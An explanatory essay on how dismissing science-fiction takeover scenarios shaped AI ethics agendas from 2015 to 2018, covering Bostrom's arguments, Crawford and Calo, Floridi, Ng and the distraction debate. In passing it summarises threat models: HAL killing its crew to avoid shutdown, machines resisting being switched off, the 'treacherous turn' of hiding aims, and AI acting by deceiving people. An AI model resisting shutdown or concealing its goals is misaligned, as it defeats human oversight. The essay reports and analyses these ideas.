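# How dismissal of science fiction scenarios shaped early AI ethics agendas

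## Background: films, warnings and two research communities up to 2015

In October 2017, ahead of a Google conference on people and AI, the company's head of AI, John Giannandrea, said the real safety question was that "if we give these systems biased data, they will be biased". He thought the idea that AI would leap to superhuman intelligence and make people obsolete had received far too much airtime. MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger* reported his remarks alongside the case of COMPAS, a program that some judges consult when deciding on parole. The news organisation ProPublica had found evidence that COMPAS was biased against minorities.

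Between 2015 and 2020, many people who spoke and wrote about AI presented some problems as the real ones by contrasting them with stories of machine takeover such as *The Terminator*. This habit can be called "contrast with fiction". It often came with the distraction argument, which holds that attention, money or talent spent on speculative risks is taken away from present harms. The two are separable, since someone can think bias is more pressing than a robot uprising without thinking that talk of uprisings takes anything away from the victims of bias. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made both claims in *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task* (2018). He called the doomsday scenarios "compelling fictions" and complained that they drew attention away from biased data and the lack of diversity among AI researchers.

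Giannandrea and Socher both worked for companies that sold AI, and the contrast was useful to them because it replaced an alarming problem with one that better data and more careful engineering might fix. Critics of those companies used it to demand outside scrutiny. Philosophers used it to argue that the takeover story misunderstands what machines are, and officials used it to steer discussion towards matters that governments already knew how to regulate.

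All of them hoped to influence an agenda, meaning the set of problems that a field, a funder or a government treats as deserving work, money or rules. Sociologists would call part of their method boundary work, a term Thomas Gieryn introduced in the 1980s for the ways a group marks off its own work as serious from work it calls unscientific. Hollywood robots are useful for this because hardly anyone wants their work to be associated with science fiction. It is harder to tell whether the contrast changed any agenda, because an author can open with the Terminator and then list priorities they would have listed anyway.

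Campaigners use "killer robots" to mean lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control of those steps. In the headline about Giannandrea, the phrase meant a superintelligent machine that nobody commands. A writer who dismissed killer robots could therefore dismiss a current arms control problem along with the film plot.

### HAL and the Terminator

The debate about AI drew on a small stock of stories. In *Artificial Intelligence—With Very Real Biases*, the researcher Kate Crawford (2017) asked newspaper readers what they pictured when they heard the words "artificial intelligence", and suggested HAL's glowing eye, a shape-shifting terminator and the voice of Samantha in the film *Her*. She then turned to hiring software and policing. HAL and the Terminator come up often in the debate, though they are quite different machines.

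In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship, and the crew believe it cannot make mistakes. When two astronauts suspect a fault and plan to disconnect it, HAL kills everyone aboard but one. HAL has no body apart from the ship and shows no hatred of people. It kills the crew because they have become an obstacle to its mission. In *The Terminator* (1984), the danger is an enemy army controlled by Skynet, a military computer network that turns on humanity and starts a nuclear war. Skynet sends an armed robot in human form back through time to murder the mother of the future resistance leader.

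The argument that worries AI safety researchers is much closer to HAL. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, argued that if a system selects whatever actions best complete its task, then avoiding anything that would stop it from pursuing the task is a natural subgoal, and being switched off would stop it. This does not require consciousness, malice or a robot body, though the mathematician Olle Häggström found that people often assume a body is necessary. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, blamed science fiction for the intuition that a program which only produces text cannot do physical harm, and answered that such a program could act through people by persuading or deceiving them. The argument may still be wrong, but rejecting everything in *The Terminator* would not refute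 it.

### A sceptical panel, 2008 to 2009

AI researchers were distinguishing myths about AI from realistic concerns before there was much of an AI ethics community. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened leading researchers for a panel on long-term futures. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

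The AAAI panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, liked the symbolism but thought the two meetings were otherwise different. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and a moratorium on their own research. Horvitz and Selman (2009) observed in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI researchers openly described their progress as somewhat disappointing.

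One subgroup examined the fears that science fiction had popularised. Its members thought that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and difficulties of using AI. They were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and of any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling outsiders how unlikely such outcomes were, and proposed "a re-focusing of attention on actionable, shorter-term challenges". But they also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study its likelihood properly.

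The panel's shorter-term challenges were privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, smooth handovers between machine and human control, and criminals or hostile governments armed with AI. A separate subgroup on ethics and law considered liability for serious errors, high-stakes decisions in medicine and weapons targeting, and machines that simulate feelings. The interim report does not mention discrimination by automated systems. The panel had introduced its 2009 list by contrasting it with fiction, and eight years later Giannandrea used much the same contrast to present bias as the top concern.

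### The warnings of 2014

The argument that the panel had doubted dates from the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. The reading list in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) includes work by Good, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in Britain in July 2014, brought the argument to a large audience.

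Three terms are needed to follow it. General AI, also known as artificial general intelligence or AGI, would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly all fields. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom argued that superintelligence could pose such a risk, and Häggström's reconstruction of the case has three premises:

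- People can build a machine vastly better than any human at the skills that matter for gaining power. Evolution produced the human brain by a crude search, and it would be strange if that search had happened on the best possible design.
- They can do so in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless its builders take great care, the machine may acquire goals very different from human ones and put them ahead of human welfare.

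Two further theses support the last premise. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same intermediate goals would be useful to a machine with nearly any final goal: staying switched on, gathering resources, improving itself and protecting its goals from change. Bostrom used these theses to derive the "treacherous turn", in which a machine hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them.

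Critics disputed different premises of the argument. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon held that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replied that this confuses facts with values, though he granted that nobody has strictly proved the premise about goals. Researchers in industry mostly disputed the premise about timing. Giannandrea said he saw no technological basis for thinking the leap was imminent, which is an objection to worrying now but doesn't address the rest of Bostrom's reasoning.

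Most people first heard that advanced AI could be dangerous from celebrities. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They began with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, and said that dismissing highly intelligent machines "as mere science fiction" might be humanity's worst mistake ever. Most of the essays that dismissed such warnings as science fiction came later. The four also named autonomous weapons as a near-term danger and economic upheaval as a medium-term one. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can.

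In August 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and described AI as potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October, he said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that its makers were "summoning the demon". He added that HAL 9000 would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he also proposed national and perhaps international regulatory oversight at the same session, and that he was an investor in an AI company, Vicarious.

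In December, when the BBC asked Hawking about the software that helped him speak, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted the chatbot designer Rollo Carpenter, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a decently long time. The next day's AFP report, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), likened Hawking's scenario to the *Terminator* films. Neither report quotes Hawking mentioning a film. Musk, by contrast, had brought up HAL unprompted. The references to fiction came partly from the people giving the warnings and partly from the journalists reporting them, so later complaints about science fiction in the debate had a real basis.

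### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Scientists and entrepreneurs who shared these worries met AI researchers in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit of which Tegmark was president, organised the private conference with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of both organisations, paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge. An open letter followed on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 initial signatories, and over 8,000 people had signed within about a year. Musk soon gave ten million dollars for research grants.

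The letter is far calmer in tone than the headlines of the previous autumn and mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. Its central demand, as published on the Future of Life Institute's page *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That was mild enough for almost anyone to sign. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in neural networks. Horvitz and Selman also signed, and the letter cites their sceptical panel as a forerunner.

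Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the list of research priorities that accompanied the letter, and they divided it into short-term and long-term priorities. The division matters because "near-term" and "long-term" became the usual labels for problems of existing AI and problems of much more capable future AI. The short-term priorities included unemployment and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. They also set out four kinds of technical work and explained three of them with a question an engineer might ask. For verification the question is "Did I build the system right?", for validity it is "Did I build the right system?", and for control it is whether a system that was built wrong can be fixed. The fourth kind, security, is keeping outsiders from manipulating the system. A robot vacuum cleaner told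 to clean up as much dirt as possible would fail on validity if it dumped its dirt on the floor so that it could clean it up again.

The long-term half uses the same four headings, but the vacuum cleaner's mistake becomes the problem of giving a very capable machine the right goals. The drafters saw the two halves as one research programme at two levels of capability. They defended the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance. A modest investment was justified even if the chance of building general AI was not high, as long as it was more than negligible. They also argued that confident predictions of impossibility had a poor record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction.

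Russell and colleagues were less scrupulous with the AAAI panel. They quoted its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, but their ellipsis omits the words in which the panel extended that scepticism to large-scale loss of control, the subject of the section where the quotation appears.

The list of short-term topics also has no item on algorithms that discriminate, either in the version that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark circulated in January 2015 or in the later one with the same title. Race, class and gender come up once, in a remark that automation may spread its losses unequally. The drafters said their examples were not exhaustive, and they had comments from scholars outside computer science, including Ryan Calo, who worked on the law of robots, and Heather Roff, who worked on autonomous weapons. Critics soon accused this circle of ignoring present-day problems. They had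 a point about discrimination, but they were wrong about weapons, privacy and jobs.

### Two communities

Researchers who could have filled the gap were meeting elsewhere, at a series of workshops on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning that began in 2014. Crawford and the fairness researchers Solon Barocas and Hanna Wallach helped write a paper for the 2016 meeting. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had already distinguished between bias that a computer system takes over from society and bias that arises in its technical design or later use. Lawyers asked whether anti-discrimination law could apply to decisions made by software, and scholars of science and technology studies, who examine how societies shape their technologies, asked who had built a system and whom it served.

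The AI ethics community grew out of these strands. Its researchers and advocates are concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems already in use. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace its momentum to visible, documented harms. They trace the AI safety community, whose main concern is keeping increasingly capable AI reliable and under human control, to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk and to technical work on making AI follow human intentions. The safety community started from an argument about machines that did not yet exist. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors found little serious research on the matter outside four non-profit institutes: the two behind the Puerto Rico meeting, Yudkowsky's in Berkeley and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

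These different origins help explain why the groups talked past each other. Fairness researchers could point to a defendant or a job applicant whom a program had wronged, while safety researchers had arguments, some mathematics and, at that time, hardly any experiments on systems like the ones that concerned them. Someone trained to ask for documented cases could easily see such reasoning as a film plot presented as scholarship.

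In 2015, though, the two research communities were not yet organised camps. Bo and colleagues date the formal growth of both fields only from the middle of that decade, and the linguist Emily Bender later denied that the two had ever been one community that could split. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" made the division look clearer than it was. Nearly all the AI then in use did a single task, so its problems were easy to separate from those of general AI. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can be put to many uses and have since made that separation harder. Häggström wants to drop the labels because many experts now expect the supposedly long-term breakthrough within a few years.

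Crawford's June 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, was the AI ethics side's first prominent reply to the warnings. Crawford challenged Musk and Bostrom by name and called worry about the singularity a distraction from the discrimination already built into machine-learning systems.

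## Essays of 2015 to 2018 that set present harms against robot takeover

Crawford's New York Times essay was one of a run of articles, interviews and talks, most of them from 2015 to 2018, that told people to stop worrying about robot takeover and look at something else. Between them they made four claims, which their authors seldom separated:

- Takeover is implausible, or so remote that nobody can usefully work on it now.
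- The people who warn of it are not experts in AI.
- Worry about it is a distraction from the harms of systems already in use.
- The worry reflects the social position of the people who have it.

A reader can accept any one of these arguments without the others, and they lead to different agendas. If takeover is implausible, that alone does not require anyone to do anything about AI. In her version of the distraction argument, Crawford identified people whom AI was already harming and called for action on their behalf.

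### Implausible, or just far away

The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi argued at the greatest length that a robot takeover was implausible. *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015) compares two opposing camps to rival churches. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. AItheists, among whom Floridi counted the philosopher John Searle, believe that computers only shuffle symbols, so there is nothing to discuss. Floridi thought both were wrong. He called true AI "utterly implausible" because nobody knew how to begin engineering it or understood much about how the brain works. But he argued that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" were still changing privacy, friendship and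 the reach of the law. He thought the serious risk was humanity's misuse of technology, and the H.A.L. in his title stands for Humanity At Large.

Floridi's best arguments are about logic. People who warn of superintelligence often say that humanity would be in deep trouble if it appeared. Floridi agreed, but added that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He was also unimpressed by the claim that superintelligence is possible, since many absurd things involve no contradiction. He answered those who extrapolate from the growth of computing power that growth can level off, and repeated a joke from The Economist that turkeys, which have more than doubled in weight since 1929, will be as big as people in 150 years if the trend continues.

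This works against someone who argues from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors in computers doubles about every two years. It is weaker against Bostrom, who wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, a close reading of the two philosophers, traces their quarrel to different standards: Bostrom thinks a catastrophe deserves planning if it is possible, while Floridi thinks it must be plausible. The insurance argument in the 2015 research priorities falls between these standards, since it requires only a more than negligible chance. Floridi needed to show that the chance was negligible, and ignorance about how to build something doesn't show that, because somebody may find out how.

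Floridi (2016) compared existing technology to a climber who has reached the top of a tree and is no nearer the moon, in the Financial Times essay *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. His evidence came from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs try to pass for human. A judge in 2015 said that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program that won the consolation prize answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Language models now answer such questions easily, so the example no longer supports his argument, though philosophers still argue about whether the models understand anything. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, published the same year, he presented Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the true state of the art. Microsoft withdrew Tay 16 hours after its release because Twitter users had taught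 it to praise Hitler.

In the remark people remember, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told the reporter of Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in February 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that hundreds of years from now people might have colonised Mars and pollution there might be killing them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". By March 2016, when Higginbotham (2016) reported one of his talks in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Ng had shortened this to a single sentence about killer robots.

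Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he had no idea how to work on a problem so far off. Many of his colleagues agreed. In a survey of AI researchers discussed on the blog Slate Star Codex, 63 per cent rated work on badly chosen machine goals as less valuable, or much less valuable, than work on the field's other problems. Safety researchers replied that the work itself would take a long time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. It argued that research should start anyway, because a good outcome would probably need several decades of research and coordination, much as climate change does. If that lead time is right, Ng's comparison with Mars is a poor one.

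Ng was also wrong about at least one large part of the distance. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* (2016), he noted that almost all the value of deep learning came from data that people had labelled by hand. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data and said nobody could predict when it would come. Large language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text, arrived within a few years. This is a reason to distrust estimates in centuries, though it does not show that AI will turn on anyone.

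### An award for alarmists

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation, announced the winner of its annual prize for the worst anti-technology idea. *Artificial Intelligence Alarmists Win ITIF's Annual Luddite Award* (2016) reported that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" won 27 per cent of a public vote among ten nominees. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking and complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frightened policymakers and eroded support for research. ITIF made its own distraction argument, that alarm draws attention away from the benefits of AI.

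Besides the winner, *The 2015 ITIF Luddite Award Nominees* lists campaigners for a ban on killer robots and American states that had limited automatic licence plate readers. Autonomous weapons and police surveillance were practical, present-day concerns, but ITIF grouped them with fears of Skynet.

Atkinson (2016), in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, set out five myths: that AI will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate the human race. On bias, he argued that an organisation that wants to discriminate doesn't need AI to do it, that unintended discrimination comes from human instructions or biased data, and that machines are in most cases less biased than people. He wanted more research on making AI safe and transparent, but he assumed AI would be fundamentally good and wanted governments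 to deal with risks "if and when they arise". His report appeared in June 2016, the same month as Crawford's essay, and dismissed both Crawford's concern about bias and Musk's about human extinction.

Dismissing fears of AI as science fiction could therefore help someone who wanted no new rules of any kind. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, described a "slippery elision" in which people reject superintelligence and then reaffirm that AI is benevolent and under human control. *Beyond Heaven and Hell*, an essay on a Lancaster University site, quotes Suchman and adds the example of a manager at a company serving Britain's National Health Service, who advised helping people to understand that AI was nothing to fear because "It's not the Terminator". The remark is true, but a patient can't learn from it whether the software works. ITIF also met some resistance within the technology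 field. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a post on a computing society's blog, objected that not all innovation is good.

### Who counted as an expert

Splinter's reporter introduced Musk and Hawking as people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote more bluntly in 2017 that claims of a pending apocalypse came almost exclusively from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, "who possess no formal training in the field". The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, machines will not win* (2017) repeated the line. A strict rule about training would also have excluded many of the sceptics, including Calo himself, Floridi, who teaches philosophy, and Atkinson, who has a doctorate in city and regional planning.

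The description was also out of date, if it had ever been accurate. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had been warning about superintelligence since at least 2014. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) listed others who had voiced concern, such as David McAllester, a fellow of AAAI with over a hundred publications. But a list of names doesn't establish what most of a field thinks. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to find out by asking researchers.

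In March 2016 AAAI sent a survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long and significant records in the field. The only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni published the result in September under a headline denying that the experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

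The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, whereas Bostrom had. Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's survey and chosen "more than 25 years", and was surprised that this was taken to mean he was not worried. They observed that the same numbers would have supported a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also answered Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI, arguing that a nuclear engineer who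 studies meltdowns is not failing to appreciate cheap electricity.

Dafoe and Russell were plainly right about what Etzioni's survey measured. Its longest category covered every date from 2041 onward, and the date someone forecasts is weak evidence of whether they would prepare for it. But neither Etzioni's survey nor Bostrom's settled how worried the field was. In his question about bad outcomes, Bostrom had researchers assume that human-level AI already existed, so they could give a worrying answer and still see no reason to change their work.

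In his published reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought claims about risk should rest on data.

The argument from expertise has since become much harder to make. In a later poll by AI Impacts, half the researchers who answered gave at least a 5 per cent probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the idea they are supposed to measure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero, though both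 have formal training. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy had already tried to use the argument against the doubters by classifying them and comparing them with sceptics in other areas of science.

### Crawford and Calo in *Nature*

Crawford and Calo helped to organise four workshops on AI that the White House held between May and July 2016. They published *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) in October, the same week that the White House published its report on the workshops. They argued that doctors, law firms, lenders and employers were already using AI to guide decisions about people, but that nobody had an agreed method for assessing how the systems affected those people over time.

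They introduced the takeover story by citing the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had written that people fear computers will become too clever and take over the world, when the real problem is that they are too stupid and have already taken it over. They then used it against the sceptics, noting that many researchers who rejected the singularity still supported putting relatively untested systems into social institutions. Unlike ITIF, they treated a low opinion of what AI can do as a reason to be more careful with it.

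Crawford and Calo cited a 2013 study which found that Google searches for first names common among black people were 25 per cent more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record checks. They also cited ProPublica's investigation, in which the risk scores mistakenly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. They granted that AI would not necessarily do worse than people, and that engineers hoped to use it to reduce human prejudice, but they worried that in some settings the disadvantages fell mainly on groups that were already badly off.

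They then went through the three usual ways of responding to such problems, and thought each valuable but all of them together inadequate.

Crawford and Calo called one approach "deploy and comply". A company releases a system, follows industry practice and the law, and fixes whatever causes a scandal. Google adjusted its image-recognition software after it labelled a black couple as gorillas. Facebook restored a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack, which it had removed under its nudity rule. Crawford and Calo also included Google's proposed "red button" for halting a system, although it came out of research on keeping control of advanced AI, and one of its two designers worked at Bostrom's institute. They included the Partnership on AI too, which Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others had formed the month before. They objected that companies act after the event and remain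 fairly free to test their products on the public.

Designers who follow the "values in design" approach ask a product's likely users what they care about, for instance through focus groups, and build those values into the product. Crawford and Calo admired this work and wanted AI developers to do more of it. But the approach usually assumes that somebody will build the system, so it gives a city or a hospital little help in deciding whether to have one at all.

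Under the remaining response, the thought experiment, Crawford and Calo discussed superintelligence and driverless cars together. In the trolley problem, which dates from 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Commentators had been asking how a driverless car should choose in such a case. Crawford and Calo wrote that this question, like "the robot apocalypse", gave a narrow frame for moral reasoning. It left out whether the money would be better spent on public transport, how safe a car must be before it is allowed on the road, and how such cars would affect congestion, the environment and employment. Their complaint was broader than the usual one about science fiction, since the trolley problem came from philosophy. They objected to any ethics that concentrates on one dramatic choice by a machine and ignores the decisions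 people make before and after it.

Alongside these they wanted a fourth approach, a "social-systems analysis", which would follow the effects of a system on everyone it touches, from its conception through design and deployment to regulation. Two of their examples show what it would involve:

- **Policing.** Chicago used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study published the previous month had found that the method made the police more likely to target certain people and did not reduce crime. An analyst would look into the history of the police data, consult the neighbourhoods concerned and use the findings of oversight bodies. They would also ask whether the police applied the same techniques to predict misconduct by their own officers.
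- **Medicine.** A system for predicting complications from pneumonia worked well in most cases, but it told doctors to send asthma patients home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the system learned from those records. The cause lay in the hospital's own procedures, which nobody would find by examining the software alone.

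The authors also asked why a wealthy investor can demand an explanation of a financial decision while a poor applicant cannot find out why a lender refused a loan. They called on governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in this kind of work, which needs lawyers, sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers as well as engineers.

The case for studying Chicago's algorithm does not depend on superintelligence being a distraction. The distraction argument appears most plainly in the line under the headline, which journal editors often write: fears about the future are "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". The milder claim in the article itself is that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate.

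This agenda later led Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, to ask whether an AI system that gives medical or legal advice should need some equivalent of a licence, and how courts should treat police searches when software can infer private facts from public behaviour. He also warned that a few firms held so much data that public research would fall behind. He thought industry's ethical codes deserved "a healthy dose of skepticism", partly because a firm could cite privacy as a reason not to share its data with anyone who wanted to check its work. He and Atkinson agreed that takeover was not worth worrying about, but they wanted opposite policies on almost everything else in AI.

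### Affluent white men and the apex predator

In a New York Times essay, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". The *Nature* article dropped this claim. Crawford added that for people who already faced marginalisation or bias, the threats had arrived. Boing Boing, a popular blog, quoted the passage and compared the predator to Skynet, which the quoted lines do not mention. Floridi had also linked the worry to wealth, calling it a "rich-world preoccupation" of leisure societies.

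Crawford observed this, and Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, later tried to explain it. His paper *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) traced a long history of people using intelligence to justify rule over others. Aristotle held that men who possess reason are natural masters and that those who lack it are natural slaves. European colonisers ranked peoples by mental ability and used the ranking to justify taking their land. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wanted to discourage the poor from having children because he thought them intellectually inferior. The American psychologists who developed intelligence tests expected the results to confirm the superiority of white, educated men.

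Cave argued that anyone raised to believe the cleverest should rule has an obvious reason to fear a cleverer machine. Men whose position rests on that belief have the most to lose, because they must either give way to the machine or give up the belief that justified their privilege. People already oppressed by those who call themselves superior may find the prospect less novel.

Cave's explanation is ingenious, but he presented the link as a hypothesis and gave no evidence that fear of superintelligence varies with race, sex or class. It also doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, because whether staying switched on is useful to a machine with almost any goal doesn't depend on who worries about it. Cave's point is stronger when applied to who sets the agenda. If a small and similar group of people decides which risks deserve money, it will probably overlook harms that none of its members suffers,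 and the list of research priorities drawn up after Puerto Rico did overlook discrimination. Cave was equally suspicious of a present-day concern, job losses among lawyers and journalists. He thought commentators dwelt on these because the professional class sees intelligence as a mark of its status, although poorer people were likely to suffer more from automated systems.

### What the distraction argument needs

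Worry about takeover harms the victims of present systems only if it uses up attention or other resources that would otherwise have gone to them. The supply must be more or less fixed, whoever controls it must be willing to devote it to present harms, and talk of takeover must not bring in more than it uses. People also call something a distraction only if they have already decided that it matters less, so anyone who thinks takeover likely will consider the attention justified. The distraction argument therefore partly depends on the claim that takeover is implausible.

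The essayists disagreed about what people were neglecting. ITIF said it was the benefits of AI, Crawford said discrimination, and Ng said unemployment. Ng told an audience at Stanford that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash unemployment, as Lynch (2017) reported for the university's business school. Floridi listed problems including environmental disasters, financial crises, famine and religious intolerance, and by that standard much of AI ethics would also count as a distraction.

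*When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, Robert Hart's May 2017 essay in Undark, calls it legitimate to worry that alarm about superintelligence draws attention away from the problems of existing AI, but finds that proponents of this view supported it only by appealing to intuition. Hart thought the alarm had more likely brought money and political interest to those problems. His example was Cave's centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which started with $13 million secured largely through the work of Cambridge's existential risk researchers. One centre is thin evidence for a general effect, though the other side had not offered any examples.

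Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) that the two kinds of work mostly did not compete for money, describing "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". In her view, donors such as Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave to safety research because they cared about advanced AI, and were unlikely to fund work that applied only to current systems. The institute's first grants had also gone partly to research on the economic and legal effects of existing AI.

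Krakovna's claim about what the donors would otherwise have done is persuasive for Musk's ten million dollars, but less so for public money, since a government office with a fixed budget may well have to choose between present harms and takeover scenarios. Ng claimed in 2016 that fear of killer AI was already causing policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", but he named no policymaker and no sum. Crawford correctly remarked that the warnings had "attracted millions of dollars" and led to many conferences, but she didn't say where the money would have gone otherwise. Krakovna also had a stake in the answer, and she didn't document her claim.

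Krakovna thought advanced AI safety had drained negligible talent from other work because the field was still very small. People who care mainly about social justice tend to choose algorithmic bias, and people who care mainly about the distant future tend to choose superintelligence. The survey figures support her view, since it is hard to see how a problem that most AI researchers consider less valuable than their other work could distract many of them. Crawford and Calo's subheading looks weakest on this point.

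The argument is strongest when it concerns attention, because newspaper space and debating time are limited and a takeover makes a better story than a loan refusal. Simeone borrows the literary scholar Rob Nixon's phrase "slow violence", for harm so gradual and dispersed that people hardly recognise it as violence, and reads Floridi as defending its victims against a more spectacular threat that competes for attention. Quartz described a small but clear instance in February 2018. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson chaired a panel of AI experts at the American Museum of Natural History in New York, and asked them about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the plot of the film *I, Robot*, which took up time they could have spent on policing or courts. When an audience member asked about hidden bias in data, Tyson replied that science was good at removing bias and that they should "rest easy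 tonight". Quartz blamed fears of Skynet that Musk had planted, although by its own account Tyson was the one who kept bringing up films.

Finding out how often this happened across the press would require a count, and experiments on whether takeover stories make people care less about present harms came only years later. Krakovna still conceded the point about attention, saying she would be "very happy if the media stopped writing about superintelligence altogether" and covered today's systems instead.

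### Safety researchers against the Terminator

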